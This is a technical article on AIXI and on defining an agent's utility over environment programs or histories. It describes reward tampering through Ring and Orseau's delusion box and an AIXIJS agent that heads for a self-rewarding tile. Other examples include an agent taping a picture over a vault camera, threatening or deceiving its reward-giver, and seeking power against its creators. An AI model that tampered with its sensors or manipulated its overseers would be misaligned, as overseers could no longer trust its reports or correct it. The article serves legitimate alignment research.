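# Defining utility over environment hypotheses in a Solomonoff-style mixture

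## AIXI, its mixture of programs, and the source of its goals

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts in a world it knows nothing about, observes the results and collects as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The model combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Sequential decision theory is a method for choosing actions by their expected results over many steps, given the probabilities of those results.

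In AIXI, the world is an unknown program, and the agent's goal comes from outside, through a number called the reward that it receives with its observations. Many human goals are different. Someone who wants a diamond to stay in a vault cares whether it is there, and values a signal that it is safe only if the signal is true. To give an AIXI-like agent such a goal, a designer would have to define utility (a numerical score for how good an outcome is) over what happens inside the programs that serve as the agent's hypotheses. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but disagree about which ones work.

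AIXI is incomputable, so it serves as a theoretical limit. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but add that a significant gap remains between the theory and AI practice.

### The loop of actions and percepts

In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_k$, which is everything the agent receives in that cycle. In AIXI, a percept consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards are real numbers and can be very sparse, such as +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing it, and 0 at all other times. AIXI stores the entire sequence of actions and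 percepts so far, called the history.

Hutter (2003) builds this loop from two Turing machines in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier introduction. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes by fixed rules. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its intermediate results, which the other machine cannot read. If the environment simulates a vault, the diamond's position is recorded somewhere on the environment's work tape. The program's internal states are the successive contents of that tape, together with whatever else the machine needs to continue. The agent receives only what the environment writes on the percept tape.

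### Environment programs and their weights

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a set of hypotheses. AIXI's set contains every program for one fixed universal Turing machine, $U$. A universal machine can emulate all others. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it, for every Turing machine $T$ there is some prefix that makes the universal machine behave as $T$ does: feed it the prefix followed by an input, and it computes what $T$ would compute on that input alone. One machine therefore covers every computable environment. An environment program $q$ takes the agent's actions and outputs percepts, which gives the notation

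$$U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m .$$

Each program $q$ starts with the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. The weight is the probability that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin spell out exactly that program. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights then sum to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. Hutter traces the scheme to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

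The weights depend on the machine, because a program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another. Switching machines lengthens a program by at most the length of an interpreter, which is a fixed number of bits, so *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* treats the resulting mixtures as equal up to a constant factor. Theorists often dismiss the difference for this reason. Genewein and colleagues warn that it may matter in practice, and it can matter for short programs, since a change of machine may reverse the order of two hypotheses that differ in length by one bit.

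Experience then removes programs. Suppose that the agent has taken certain actions and received certain percepts. A program that would have answered those actions with any other percepts is wrong, and its weight drops to zero. The survivors keep their relative weights. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the evidence. For a deterministic program that second factor is either 1 or 0. After a history $h$, the probability of a surviving program $q$ is

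$$w(q \mid h) = \frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q' \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q')}} .$$

Noisy worlds need no separate treatment, Hutter argues, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The universal mixture, written $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi), adds up these weights. Its value for a sequence of percepts, given the actions, is the total weight of the programs that produce those percepts in response to those actions:

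$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_t) = \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_t)=e_1 \ldots e_t} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines the mixture slightly differently, as a weighted sum over environments that may themselves be random. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Some programs respond to a few actions and then never print another percept, and no algorithm can remove them all. The total weight of all continuations of a history can therefore be less than the weight of the history itself. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses whether to treat the missing weight as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next.

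### The action formula

Hutter's 2012 overview states AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_i$, $o_i$ and $r_i$ are the action, observation and reward in cycle $i$.
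- $q$ is an environment program, $\ell(q)$ its length in bits, and $U$ the universal machine that runs it.
- $\sum_{o_i r_i}$ adds up over every percept that could arrive in cycle $i$.
- $\max_{a_i}$ takes the best value that any action in cycle $i$ can achieve, and $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the best action itself.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete possible future, with all its actions and percepts up to cycle $m$, the last sum is the universal mixture, the total weight of the programs that would produce this future together with the past. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing, so the sum already excludes failed hypotheses. The square bracket holds the reward that the agent would collect in this future. Multiplying the two and adding over possible percepts gives an expected reward, except that the formula doesn't divide by the total weight of the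 surviving programs. Dividing would scale every action's score by the same positive number, so it wouldn't change which action the agent chooses.

Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the percept of cycle $k$ before it picks its action in cycle $k+1$, and can adapt its choice to that percept. Hutter compares this to how a chess program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's replies.

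AIXI is optimal on average, in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is limit computable. Cruder approximations can be run, and Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Pacman by trial and error without being given the rules.

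### Reward as part of the percept

A program $q$ affects the action formula only through its length and the percepts it prints, which include the rewards in the square bracket. Two programs of equal length that print the same percepts for every sequence of actions therefore make the same contribution, even if their work tapes and other internal states differ.

In 2003 Hutter described the central difficulty of AI as designers not knowing in advance what environment an agent will operate in or what utility function it should have. The universal mixture deals with the unknown environment, and the reward deals with the unknown utility function by leaving the goal to whoever controls the signal, so the agent needs no description of the goal in advance. Hutter expected that humans would be the agent's environment and would want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, so he put their verdict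 into the agent's input.

A hypothesis can still contain facts that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues describe each of AIXI's hypotheses as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each change of state and each action. One program in the mixture might compute its reward by checking whether a simulated diamond is still in a simulated vault. Another might check only the picture from a simulated camera. AIXI learns which rule fits its experience, but in both cases it maximises the resulting number. If an action raises that number while the diamond disappears, the formula includes no penalty for the loss.

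Other utilities can replace the sum of rewards in the square bracket. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau define a more general agent with a function $u(h)$ that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every history $h$. AIXI is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the latest reward. Such a function is called a history-based utility because it depends only on actions and percepts, whereas a state-based utility also depends on the internal states of an environment program. Wyeth and Hutter note that a reward maximiser would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, so a utility function that the user can specify separately might be preferable for AI safety. The utility functions they study are history-based.

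### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave the trouble with percept-based goals its best-known form. They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. Formally, they split the environment into an inner environment and the box. The agent's action then has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and sends back an observation $o^e_t$. On its way to the agent this observation passes through the box, which runs the program $d_t$ on it, so that the agent receives

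$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t) .$$

At first $d_t$ is the identity function, so observations pass through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read $d_t$. The agent has to learn by exploring that its actions have two parts.

In Ring and Orseau's notation the reward is a component of the observation, so the box can rewrite that too. A program that ignores its input and always outputs the maximum reward of 1 earns more than the agent could without tampering, and they argue that a reward-maximising agent will install such a program once it is sufficiently confident that the box exists. The box is imaginary, but any agent in the physical world has some control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors. Hibbard compares the box to wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

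According to the LessWrong page *delusion box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before the delusion box was proposed that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In 2012, Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not "take drugs" by hacking its reward system, because an early death would reduce its long-term reward, although he pointed readers to Ring and Orseau's paper. His reason applies only to delusions that kill the agent, so it gives an agent no grounds to refuse a safe one.

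*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with accompanying software, gives a small demonstration. It placed a Bayesian agent in a grid to look for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile altered the agent so that all its later percepts were maximally rewarding. The agent could plan six steps ahead, and as soon as the second tile came within that range, it stopped searching and headed for that tile. Once the agent reached it, all actions were equally good. The programmer had put the tile there, so the result illustrates the logic of the formula but doesn't show how easily an agent would find such a shortcut by itself.

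Hibbard responded by defining utility on a model of the environment that the agent infers from its history, rather than on its observations. Utility then depends on the internal workings of the hypotheses, which AIXI's formula has no term for.

### A diamond in a vault

For example, suppose a camera watches a vault that holds a diamond. The agent chooses once between guarding the vault and taping a picture of the diamond over the lens. Suppose also that its past experience has ruled out every environment program except A, which is 20 bits long, and B, which is 21 bits long. Their weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-21}$, which normalize to 2/3 and 1/3.

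| Action | Program A (weight 2/3) | Program B (weight 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| guard | diamond stays; camera shows a diamond | diamond lost; camera shows an empty vault |
| tape | diamond lost; camera shows a diamond | diamond lost; camera shows a diamond |

The first utility function is 1 when the camera image shows a diamond and 0 when it does not. Guarding earns 1 under A and 0 under B, so its expected utility is 2/3. Taping earns 1 under both programs, so its expected utility is 1 and the agent tapes the lens. AIXI would do the same if its reward came from an automatic check of the image. The tape is a crude delusion box, replacing every image with the same picture.

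Now let the utility be 1 when the diamond stays in the vault and 0 when it is lost. Guarding again scores 2/3. Taping scores 0 because the diamond is gone under both programs, so the agent guards.

Guarding also lets the agent learn which program is right, because A and B then produce different images. After taping, both programs produce the same image, so the agent learns nothing about the vault and the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3.

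In this example a designer could get the right choice by penalising the action of taping, but only by knowing beforehand what taping does in each program. The entries about the diamond come from the same advance knowledge. They are in English, while the mixture holds only a string of 20 bits and a string of 21 bits, which leave symbols on a work tape when run. A single rule can score camera images because percepts have the same format in every program, but the diamond has no common format. It is therefore unclear what a utility function on the diamond should take as its input when the world is an unknown program.

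## The view that utility over histories is enough

Environment programs have no common format for representing a diamond. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping utility a function of actions and percepts and dropping only the reward. The argument is that two agents with the same history have the same evidence, whatever programs generate their worlds, so hidden facts can influence their choices only through the estimates that the history supports. If a designer can build those estimates into the utility function in advance, a function of the history alone will lead to the same choices as a function of the diamond's position.

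A history also contains more than the latest image. In the vault example, the camera test failed because it scored only the image, not the action before it. A function of the whole history can give a diamond image the value 1 after guarding and 0 after taping.

### Replacing the reward sum

*Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch's post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility function over histories. In her example of the problem with rewards, a man called Bob rewards AIXI by pressing a button. Because only the button press counts, a capable agent would work out that it can threaten Bob, deceive him or replace him with someone more compliant. Computing the reward in a small box and showing it on a screen doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could tamper with the box.

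Heinisch changes only the square bracket in AIXI's formula, replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function $u(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m)$ on the complete history up to the last cycle $m$. The reward sum is one such function, so the new design can express every goal the old one could. Heinisch calls the new design strictly harder to specify and strictly safer, both because the designer has to know the utility function ahead of time. A commenter on the post doubted that it is safer, because the agent still has only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

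A history can also carry information about the goal. Heinisch considers a screen, visible to the agent, that may display a different goal in each cycle. If the agent judged its whole future by the goal on the screen now, it would plan for opportunities that it will predictably not take once the goal changes. If it judged everything by the goal on the screen at the end, it would arrange for an easy one to appear there. Heinisch leaned towards judging each cycle by the goal shown in that cycle, although she conceded in the discussion that such an agent might also replace its goal with an easy one if enough cycles remained. All three rules are functions of the same history, so defining the goal over histories instead of rewards still leaves much of the design work to be done.

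Dropping the reward also allows utility to be unbounded, since a utility function on histories can grow without limit. Rewards have a highest and a lowest value because they come from a finite set of percepts. If the agent's life has a last cycle, expected utility is still finite, because only finitely many histories are possible. For an endless life, de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) that an unbounded computable utility function on percept sequences has no finite expected value under a prior resembling Solomonoff's.

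In the proof, a program's weight falls at a computable rate as its length increases, but the largest number that programs up to a given length can print eventually outgrows every computable function. Some environments therefore produce percept sequences whose utility more than makes up for the environments' small weight. Infinitely many of these environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge. A bounded utility function avoids this.

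De Blanc also thought that defining utility on percepts might be the paper's most questionable assumption. He compared it to supposing that a person cares about their perception of family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. A defender of utility over histories can reply by appealing to what a function of percepts can express.

### Averaging over the programs

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, proposed giving every program $q$ its own utility function $u_q$. In a follow-up post, Heinisch proved that an agent with a single utility function on histories can make any choices that an agent with a separate function for each program can make, and vice versa.

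Going from one function to many is trivial, since the designer can set $u_q = u$ for every program. Going from many to one takes an average. Consider one complete future $h$, with all its actions and percepts. In an agent with separate utility functions, $h$ contributes this amount to the score of the actions that lead to it:

$$\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u_q(h)$$

Now divide by the total weight of the consistent programs and call the result $u(h)$:

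$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u_q(h)}{\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

An agent with this single function multiplies $u(h)$ by the universal mixture, which is the denominator of $u(h)$, so the two cancel and $h$ contributes the same amount as before. Since this holds for every complete future, the sums and maxima in the action formula use the same numbers, and both agents choose the same actions. If no program is consistent with $h$, then $h$ has zero weight and $u(h)$ can have any value.

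The conversion also works for utility on internal states. The actions a deterministic program receives determine its entire run, including the contents of its work tape. So $u_q(h)$ can be 1 if a diamond is still recorded on the tape of $q$ after the actions in $h$, and 0 otherwise.

With the vault's earlier weights (2/3 for A, 1/3 for B) and utility on the diamond's position, the conversion gives:

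| History | Consistent programs | Converted utility |
|---|---|---|
| guard, then a diamond image | A | 1 |
| guard, then an image of an empty vault | B | 0 |
| tape, then a diamond image | A and B | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 0 |
| tape, then an image of an empty vault | none | any value |

Guarding scores 2/3 and taping scores 0, the same as with utility on the diamond's position, so the agent guards again. The table contains the penalty for taping that a designer might have added by hand, but here the penalty follows from what each program does with the diamond.

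### What the conversion costs

In this table the weights of A and B do not affect the utilities, because programs that share a history agree about the diamond. If the vault under A were instead strong enough to keep the diamond safe while the agent tapes the lens, the taped history would have a utility of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. On a universal machine where A takes 21 bits and B takes 20, the same history would have a utility of 1/3. The designer values the diamond equally in both cases. The converted function mixes that value with the agent's prior beliefs, so anyone who changes the machine or corrects the weights must also recompute the utility. Ordinary learning does not require this, because $u$ already scores complete histories and leaves out the programs that contradict them.

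The conversion also makes the utility function harder to compute. A function is enumerable from below, or lower semicomputable in the papers on AIXI, if some program can print estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. If a function is only limit computable, also called approximable, the estimates may both rise and fall before converging. If the functions $u_q$ are non-negative and a single procedure enumerates all of them from below, then the numerator of the average is enumerable too, because further search only adds non-negative terms and raises existing estimates. But the denominator also rises as the search finds more programs, which lowers the quotient, so estimates of the average can fall as well as rise.

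For example, suppose that a search first finds a consistent 20-bit program that keeps the diamond safe, so the estimate of $u(h)$ is 1. The search then finds a 21-bit program in which the diamond is lost, and the estimate falls to 2/3. Another 20-bit program that keeps the diamond safe raises it to 4/5. The estimates converge in the limit, but the search never yields a guaranteed lower bound. Leike and Hutter found the same pattern in Solomonoff's prediction rule, which also divides one enumerable weight by another. Its conditional probabilities are limit computable, but no algorithm can enumerate them from below or from above.

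Because of this loss of enumerability, Heinisch tentatively recommended giving each program its own utility function. These functions stay enumerable if the designer starts from a single enumerable function. The loss matters less for the agent than for $u(h)$ alone, because the action formula multiplies $u(h)$ by the mixture, which cancels the denominator. The score of each complete future is therefore as easy to enumerate as with separate functions.

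A larger problem is that the designer needs the functions $u_q$ before averaging them. Filling in the vault table required knowing what A and B do with the diamond, and the averaging formula doesn't provide that information. Heinisch wrote in her first post that "we can just define" a utility function, but immediately added that this phrase stood for the really hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns we value. The lemma is a strong argument that histories suffice to represent an agent's choices, but it doesn't help a designer who doesn't yet know which histories are good.

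### Programs that stop printing

Putting utility on histories raises a question that AIXI's reward sum answers by default, namely what a history is worth if it ends early. Because some programs stop printing, the universal mixture can lose weight from one step to the next, and mathematicians call a weighting of this kind a semimeasure. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and a next action $a$, it is

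$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a) ,$$

or 1 minus the total probability of all possible next percepts.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further percept takes no further action. They proved that for an agent maximising expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The value 0 follows from summing rewards, because there are none to add after death.

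In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged, because every option gets worse by the same amount. Under this default, the same change can alter the agent's choices, because the value of dying stays at 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. AIXI has to learn its environment, and whatever the true risk, its estimated chance of death falls towards zero along the history it experiences. The estimate can remain high for actions it has never tried.

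Even with rewards, the treatment of endings depends on the formula. Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an infinite life counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. AIXI chooses the tiny reward under the original definition, but the reward of 1 under a recursive definition that counts each reward as it arrives.

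### AIXI with a general utility function

In a December 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter give the most careful mathematical treatment of the history-based view. Their utility function $u$ assigns a non-negative number to every finite and infinite history, so the designer explicitly decides the utility of a history that ends early. The percepts need not include rewards. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture.

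They require $u$ to be continuous. For any infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first $n$ steps must approach its own utility as $n$ grows, so events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference. Because the sets of actions and percepts are finite, $u$ is also bounded, which rules out de Blanc's divergence.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Any sequence of better and better policies has a subsequence that agrees with some limit policy for more and more steps, and continuity ensures that the limit policy's value is the limit of the subsequence's values. Wyeth and Hutter show how a best policy can fail to exist without continuity, using an agent that can wait or stop. The agent gets $1 - 1/t$ if it first stops at step $t$ and 0 if it never stops. Stopping one step later is always better, but the limit of these policies is to wait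 forever, which gets 0.

The condition excludes some natural goals for the vault. Suppose that $u$ is 1 if the camera shows the diamond in every cycle forever, and 0 otherwise. Then $u$ isn't continuous, because two histories can agree for any number of cycles before the diamond disappears in one of them, and their utilities still differ by 1. A function that adds up the cycles in which the diamond is visible, with shrinking weights for later cycles, is continuous.

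### Reading the missing weight as ignorance

If the semimeasure loss is a chance of death, the expected utility is an ordinary average that includes finite histories, each with the utility the designer assigned to it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops printing may be a hypothesis that has failed to predict. The loss then reflects a defect in the agent's predictor and represents ignorance about what comes next.

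Wyeth and Hutter model this ignorance by replacing the single probability distribution with a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These distributions differ in how they spread the missing weight over the possible continuations. The agent then needs a rule for making choices based on the whole set, and they examine the Choquet integral, a form of expected value that works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

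The Choquet integral can be understood by calculating an ordinary expected value in an unusual way. One normally multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the products. The same answer comes from taking every level $b$, finding the probability that the utility is at least $b$, and adding these probabilities over all levels. For a non-negative utility, the Choquet integral applies this method to a semimeasure:

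$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

Suppose one cycle remains and the next percept must be one of two images. The history with the first image has utility 1, and the history with the second has utility 0.2. Programs that print the first image have total weight 1/2, programs that print the second have 1/4, and programs that print nothing have the remaining 1/4. Both histories have utility of at least 0.2, and the set of all histories has weight 1, so the utility levels up to 0.2 contribute 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Only the first history has utility above 0.2, and it has weight 1/2, so the levels from 0.2 to 1 contribute 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. The total is 0.6.

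Assigning the missing quarter to the second image also gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.6. For these semimeasures, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst continuation. If death has a utility of 0, the death reading gives 0.55. Ignoring the silent programs and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 gives about 0.73.

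When the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the Choquet integral of the reward sum equals the recursive value, because the worst continuation is a run of zeros, which is worth the same as being dead. When 0 is not a possible reward, the two can differ, as Wyeth and Hutter show with an environment they call "perilous". In each cycle, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the action's number, but action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

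An agent that always chooses action 1 collects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a 1/2 chance of receiving its first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving its second, and so on. Its recursive value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3} .$$

Action 1 is therefore better under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than 2/3. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation after an interruption is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the integral comes to 4/3. Always choosing action 1 still has a value of 1, because no weight is missing, so the agent would choose the perilous action under the ignorance reading. Assuming the worst leads to the riskier choice here because the worst case still gives some reward after an interruption, whereas the death reading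 gives none.

The two readings also differ in computability. If $u$ is continuous and enumerable from below, the best achievable Choquet value is also enumerable from below, as is the Choquet value of any policy whose probabilities are. This can fail under the death reading, for instance when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter are cautious about the benefit, because the approximately optimal version of AIXI that Leike and Hutter constructed needs only limit computability, and the new result doesn't improve on that. Updating on a history also brings back a division by the history's weight, which often destroys enumerability. For the same reason, Heinisch's converted utility is generally only approximable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

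The two acknowledge that ignorance by itself doesn't justify assuming the worst either, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the weights instead. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

### Where internal states drop out

Wyeth and Hutter's hypotheses are semimeasures, which assign probabilities to percepts and have no work tape, so their utility functions cannot take a diamond's position as an input. Wyeth adds in the same post that he doesn't imagine a safe but useful utility function is easy to write down, and that the paper doesn't address that problem directly.

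A designer could still define utility on the internal states of programs, average it with Heinisch's formula and use the result in this framework, provided that the result is continuous. But the averaging would discard information about programs that stop printing. Two programs may print the same percepts and stop printing at the same point, but one may keep computing with the diamond still recorded in its simulated vault, while the other has lost it. Both give the agent the same finite history, and a history-based function can assign that history only one value.

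## The view that every program should get its own utility

A utility function that takes the program itself as an input, as Mennen proposed in 2012, can score two programs differently even if they produce the same history.

A function of the history can penalise actions that look like tampering with the camera, but Mennen, replying to Heinisch's first post, objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in such a penalty. The designer would have to get the penalty exactly right, and Heinisch's formula offers little help with that.

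His alternative is a utility function $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$, where $q$ is an environment program and $a_1 \ldots a_m$ are all the actions the agent takes in its life. The function doesn't need percepts as a separate input because the program and the actions together determine everything that happens, including the percepts.

### Moving the utility inside the sum

In AIXI's formula, one complete future contributes its total reward multiplied by its weight under the universal mixture:

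$$[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,]\; \xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

A designer cannot simply write $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ in place of the rewards, because this expression doesn't refer to any particular program $q$. The mixture has already added up the weights of all the programs that fit the future. Mennen therefore writes the mixture out as a sum:

$$[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

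Every program in this sum prints the same percepts, and so the same rewards. The bracket is therefore a constant, and multiplying each term by it gives the same result as multiplying the total:

$$\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=e_1 \ldots e_m} [\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,]\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Up to this point the agent is still AIXI. But each program now has its own copy of the reward sum, which the designer can replace with the utility of that program's run. The full formula becomes

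$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=e_1 \ldots e_m} u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

Percepts no longer have utility of their own, but the agent still uses them to rule out programs. Suppose the diamond is in the left vault under program A, which has probability 2/3, and in the right vault under program B, which has probability 1/3. In the first cycle the agent can switch on a lamp so that the camera shows where the diamond is, or it can leave the room dark. In the second cycle it locks one vault, and a thief empties the other. Utility is 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is stolen.

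If the room stays dark, A and B print the same black image, so the agent has to choose one vault for both programs. Locking the left vault scores 2/3. If the lamp is on, the two programs print different images, and the formula takes a separate maximum after each image. The agent locks the correct vault in both cases and scores 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. It therefore switches on the lamp, although the utility function does not refer to the camera.

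Heinisch liked the proposal because it follows the steps a person would take when writing a utility function. The person would first work out how the environment could have produced the observations, then judge that situation. By her lemma, a function on histories can reproduce the agent's choices, so the advantage of Mennen's version is that it expresses the goal more directly.

### Earlier versions by Hay and Dai

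Mennen later added a note to his post to say that a similar formulation already existed. In a set of lecture slides, Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, defined utility on a variable he called the effect, which can be anything in the environment that people care about, such as the temperature of a room or the state of the universe for the next $T$ years. If the effect is the environment's whole sequence of states $s$, a complete history $h$ has the expected utility

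$$\sum_s u(s)\, P(s \mid h) ,$$

where $P(s \mid h)$ is the probability of that sequence of states given the history. In Mennen's agent, a program and its actions determine $s$, and the program's updated weight supplies the probability.

Hay's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. The agent sees one region of the grid and controls another. Its utility is the number of gliders on the whole grid, so it has to infer the gliders it cannot see.

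Hay also pointed out that the agent tests its prediction of the next percept in every cycle and can learn from its errors, but generally has no such test for its estimate of an effect, such as the gliders outside its view. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because the reward is part of the percept. Even perfect knowledge of which percepts follow which actions would not determine the value of the effect, because the designer may define the effect as anything.

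Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treated the agent as a subroutine that the world's program calls. Its output influences how the rest of the program runs. The agent has preferences about execution histories, which are complete records of such runs. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility function on each program's execution are enough to represent them. Using $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for the probabilities gives the same weighted sum as in Mennen's formula.

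Dai's general case allows preferences that no such sum can express. An agent might want the diamond to survive in at least one of two programs, A and B, and not care whether it survives in both. Its survival in A then adds value only if it is lost in B, so no separate scores for A and B can add up to the right totals. Dai therefore defined utility on a list containing one execution history for each program. His agent also ignores programs that its current choice cannot affect, instead of deleting those that contradict the evidence.

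All of this assumes that someone has translated preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. Dai called doing this faithfully a major open problem. McAllister's more formal restatement, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), requires whoever specifies the algorithm to supply a set of possible execution histories for each program.

### Agents that never stop acting

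Mennen's formula assumes a last cycle $m$. For an endless life, Hutter let AIXI look ahead to a cycle far beyond the current one and ignore everything later. This doesn't suit Mennen's utility function, which is supposed to receive everything needed to determine what happens, because the actions after that cycle would be missing. He therefore removed the horizon and let the agent compare whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible sequence of percepts:

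$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \; \sup_{p} \sum_{q \text{ consistent with the past}} u(q, a_1 a_2 a_3 \ldots)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the policies that match the agent's past actions and choose $a_k$ next, and $a_1 a_2 a_3 \ldots$ is the infinite sequence of actions that $p$ produces in the world of $q$. The supremum, written $\sup$, is the smallest number that no policy's score exceeds. It replaces the maximum because there may be no best policy among infinitely many.

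Mennen gave an example of what can then go wrong, using the same utilities as Wyeth and Hutter's agent that can wait or stop. The agent gets $1 - 1/n$ if it first plays action $b$ in cycle $n$, and 0 if it always plays action $a$. In cycle 1,000, playing $b$ gives 0.999, while playing $a$ lets the agent play $b$ later. The supremum of the utilities it could get by waiting is 1, so the formula selects $a$. The same happens in every other cycle, so the agent never plays $b$ and ends up with 0.

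Mennen's repair is a continuity condition like Wyeth and Hutter's, but he applies it to action sequences and to each program separately. If infinite action sequences agree with a limit sequence for more and more cycles, their utilities for that program must approach the limit's utility.

With this condition and a bounded utility function, Mennen proved that the agent achieves the supremum. He found a series of policies whose scores approach the supremum and whose choices agree with the agent's on more and more percept sequences. By continuity, each program's utility converges to its value under the agent's policy, though some programs may take far longer than others. Since the weights of all programs sum to at most 1, the total weight of programs still far from their limits shrinks to 0. These programs can change the expected utility by at most their total weight times the range of $u$, so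 their effect also shrinks to 0.

Mennen suggested that a designer who rejects the continuity condition could choose a small number $\varepsilon$ at the start, pick any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, and have the agent follow it forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent in the example could commit to playing $b$ in cycle 1,001. It has to keep that commitment, because recalculating every cycle would bring back the postponement.

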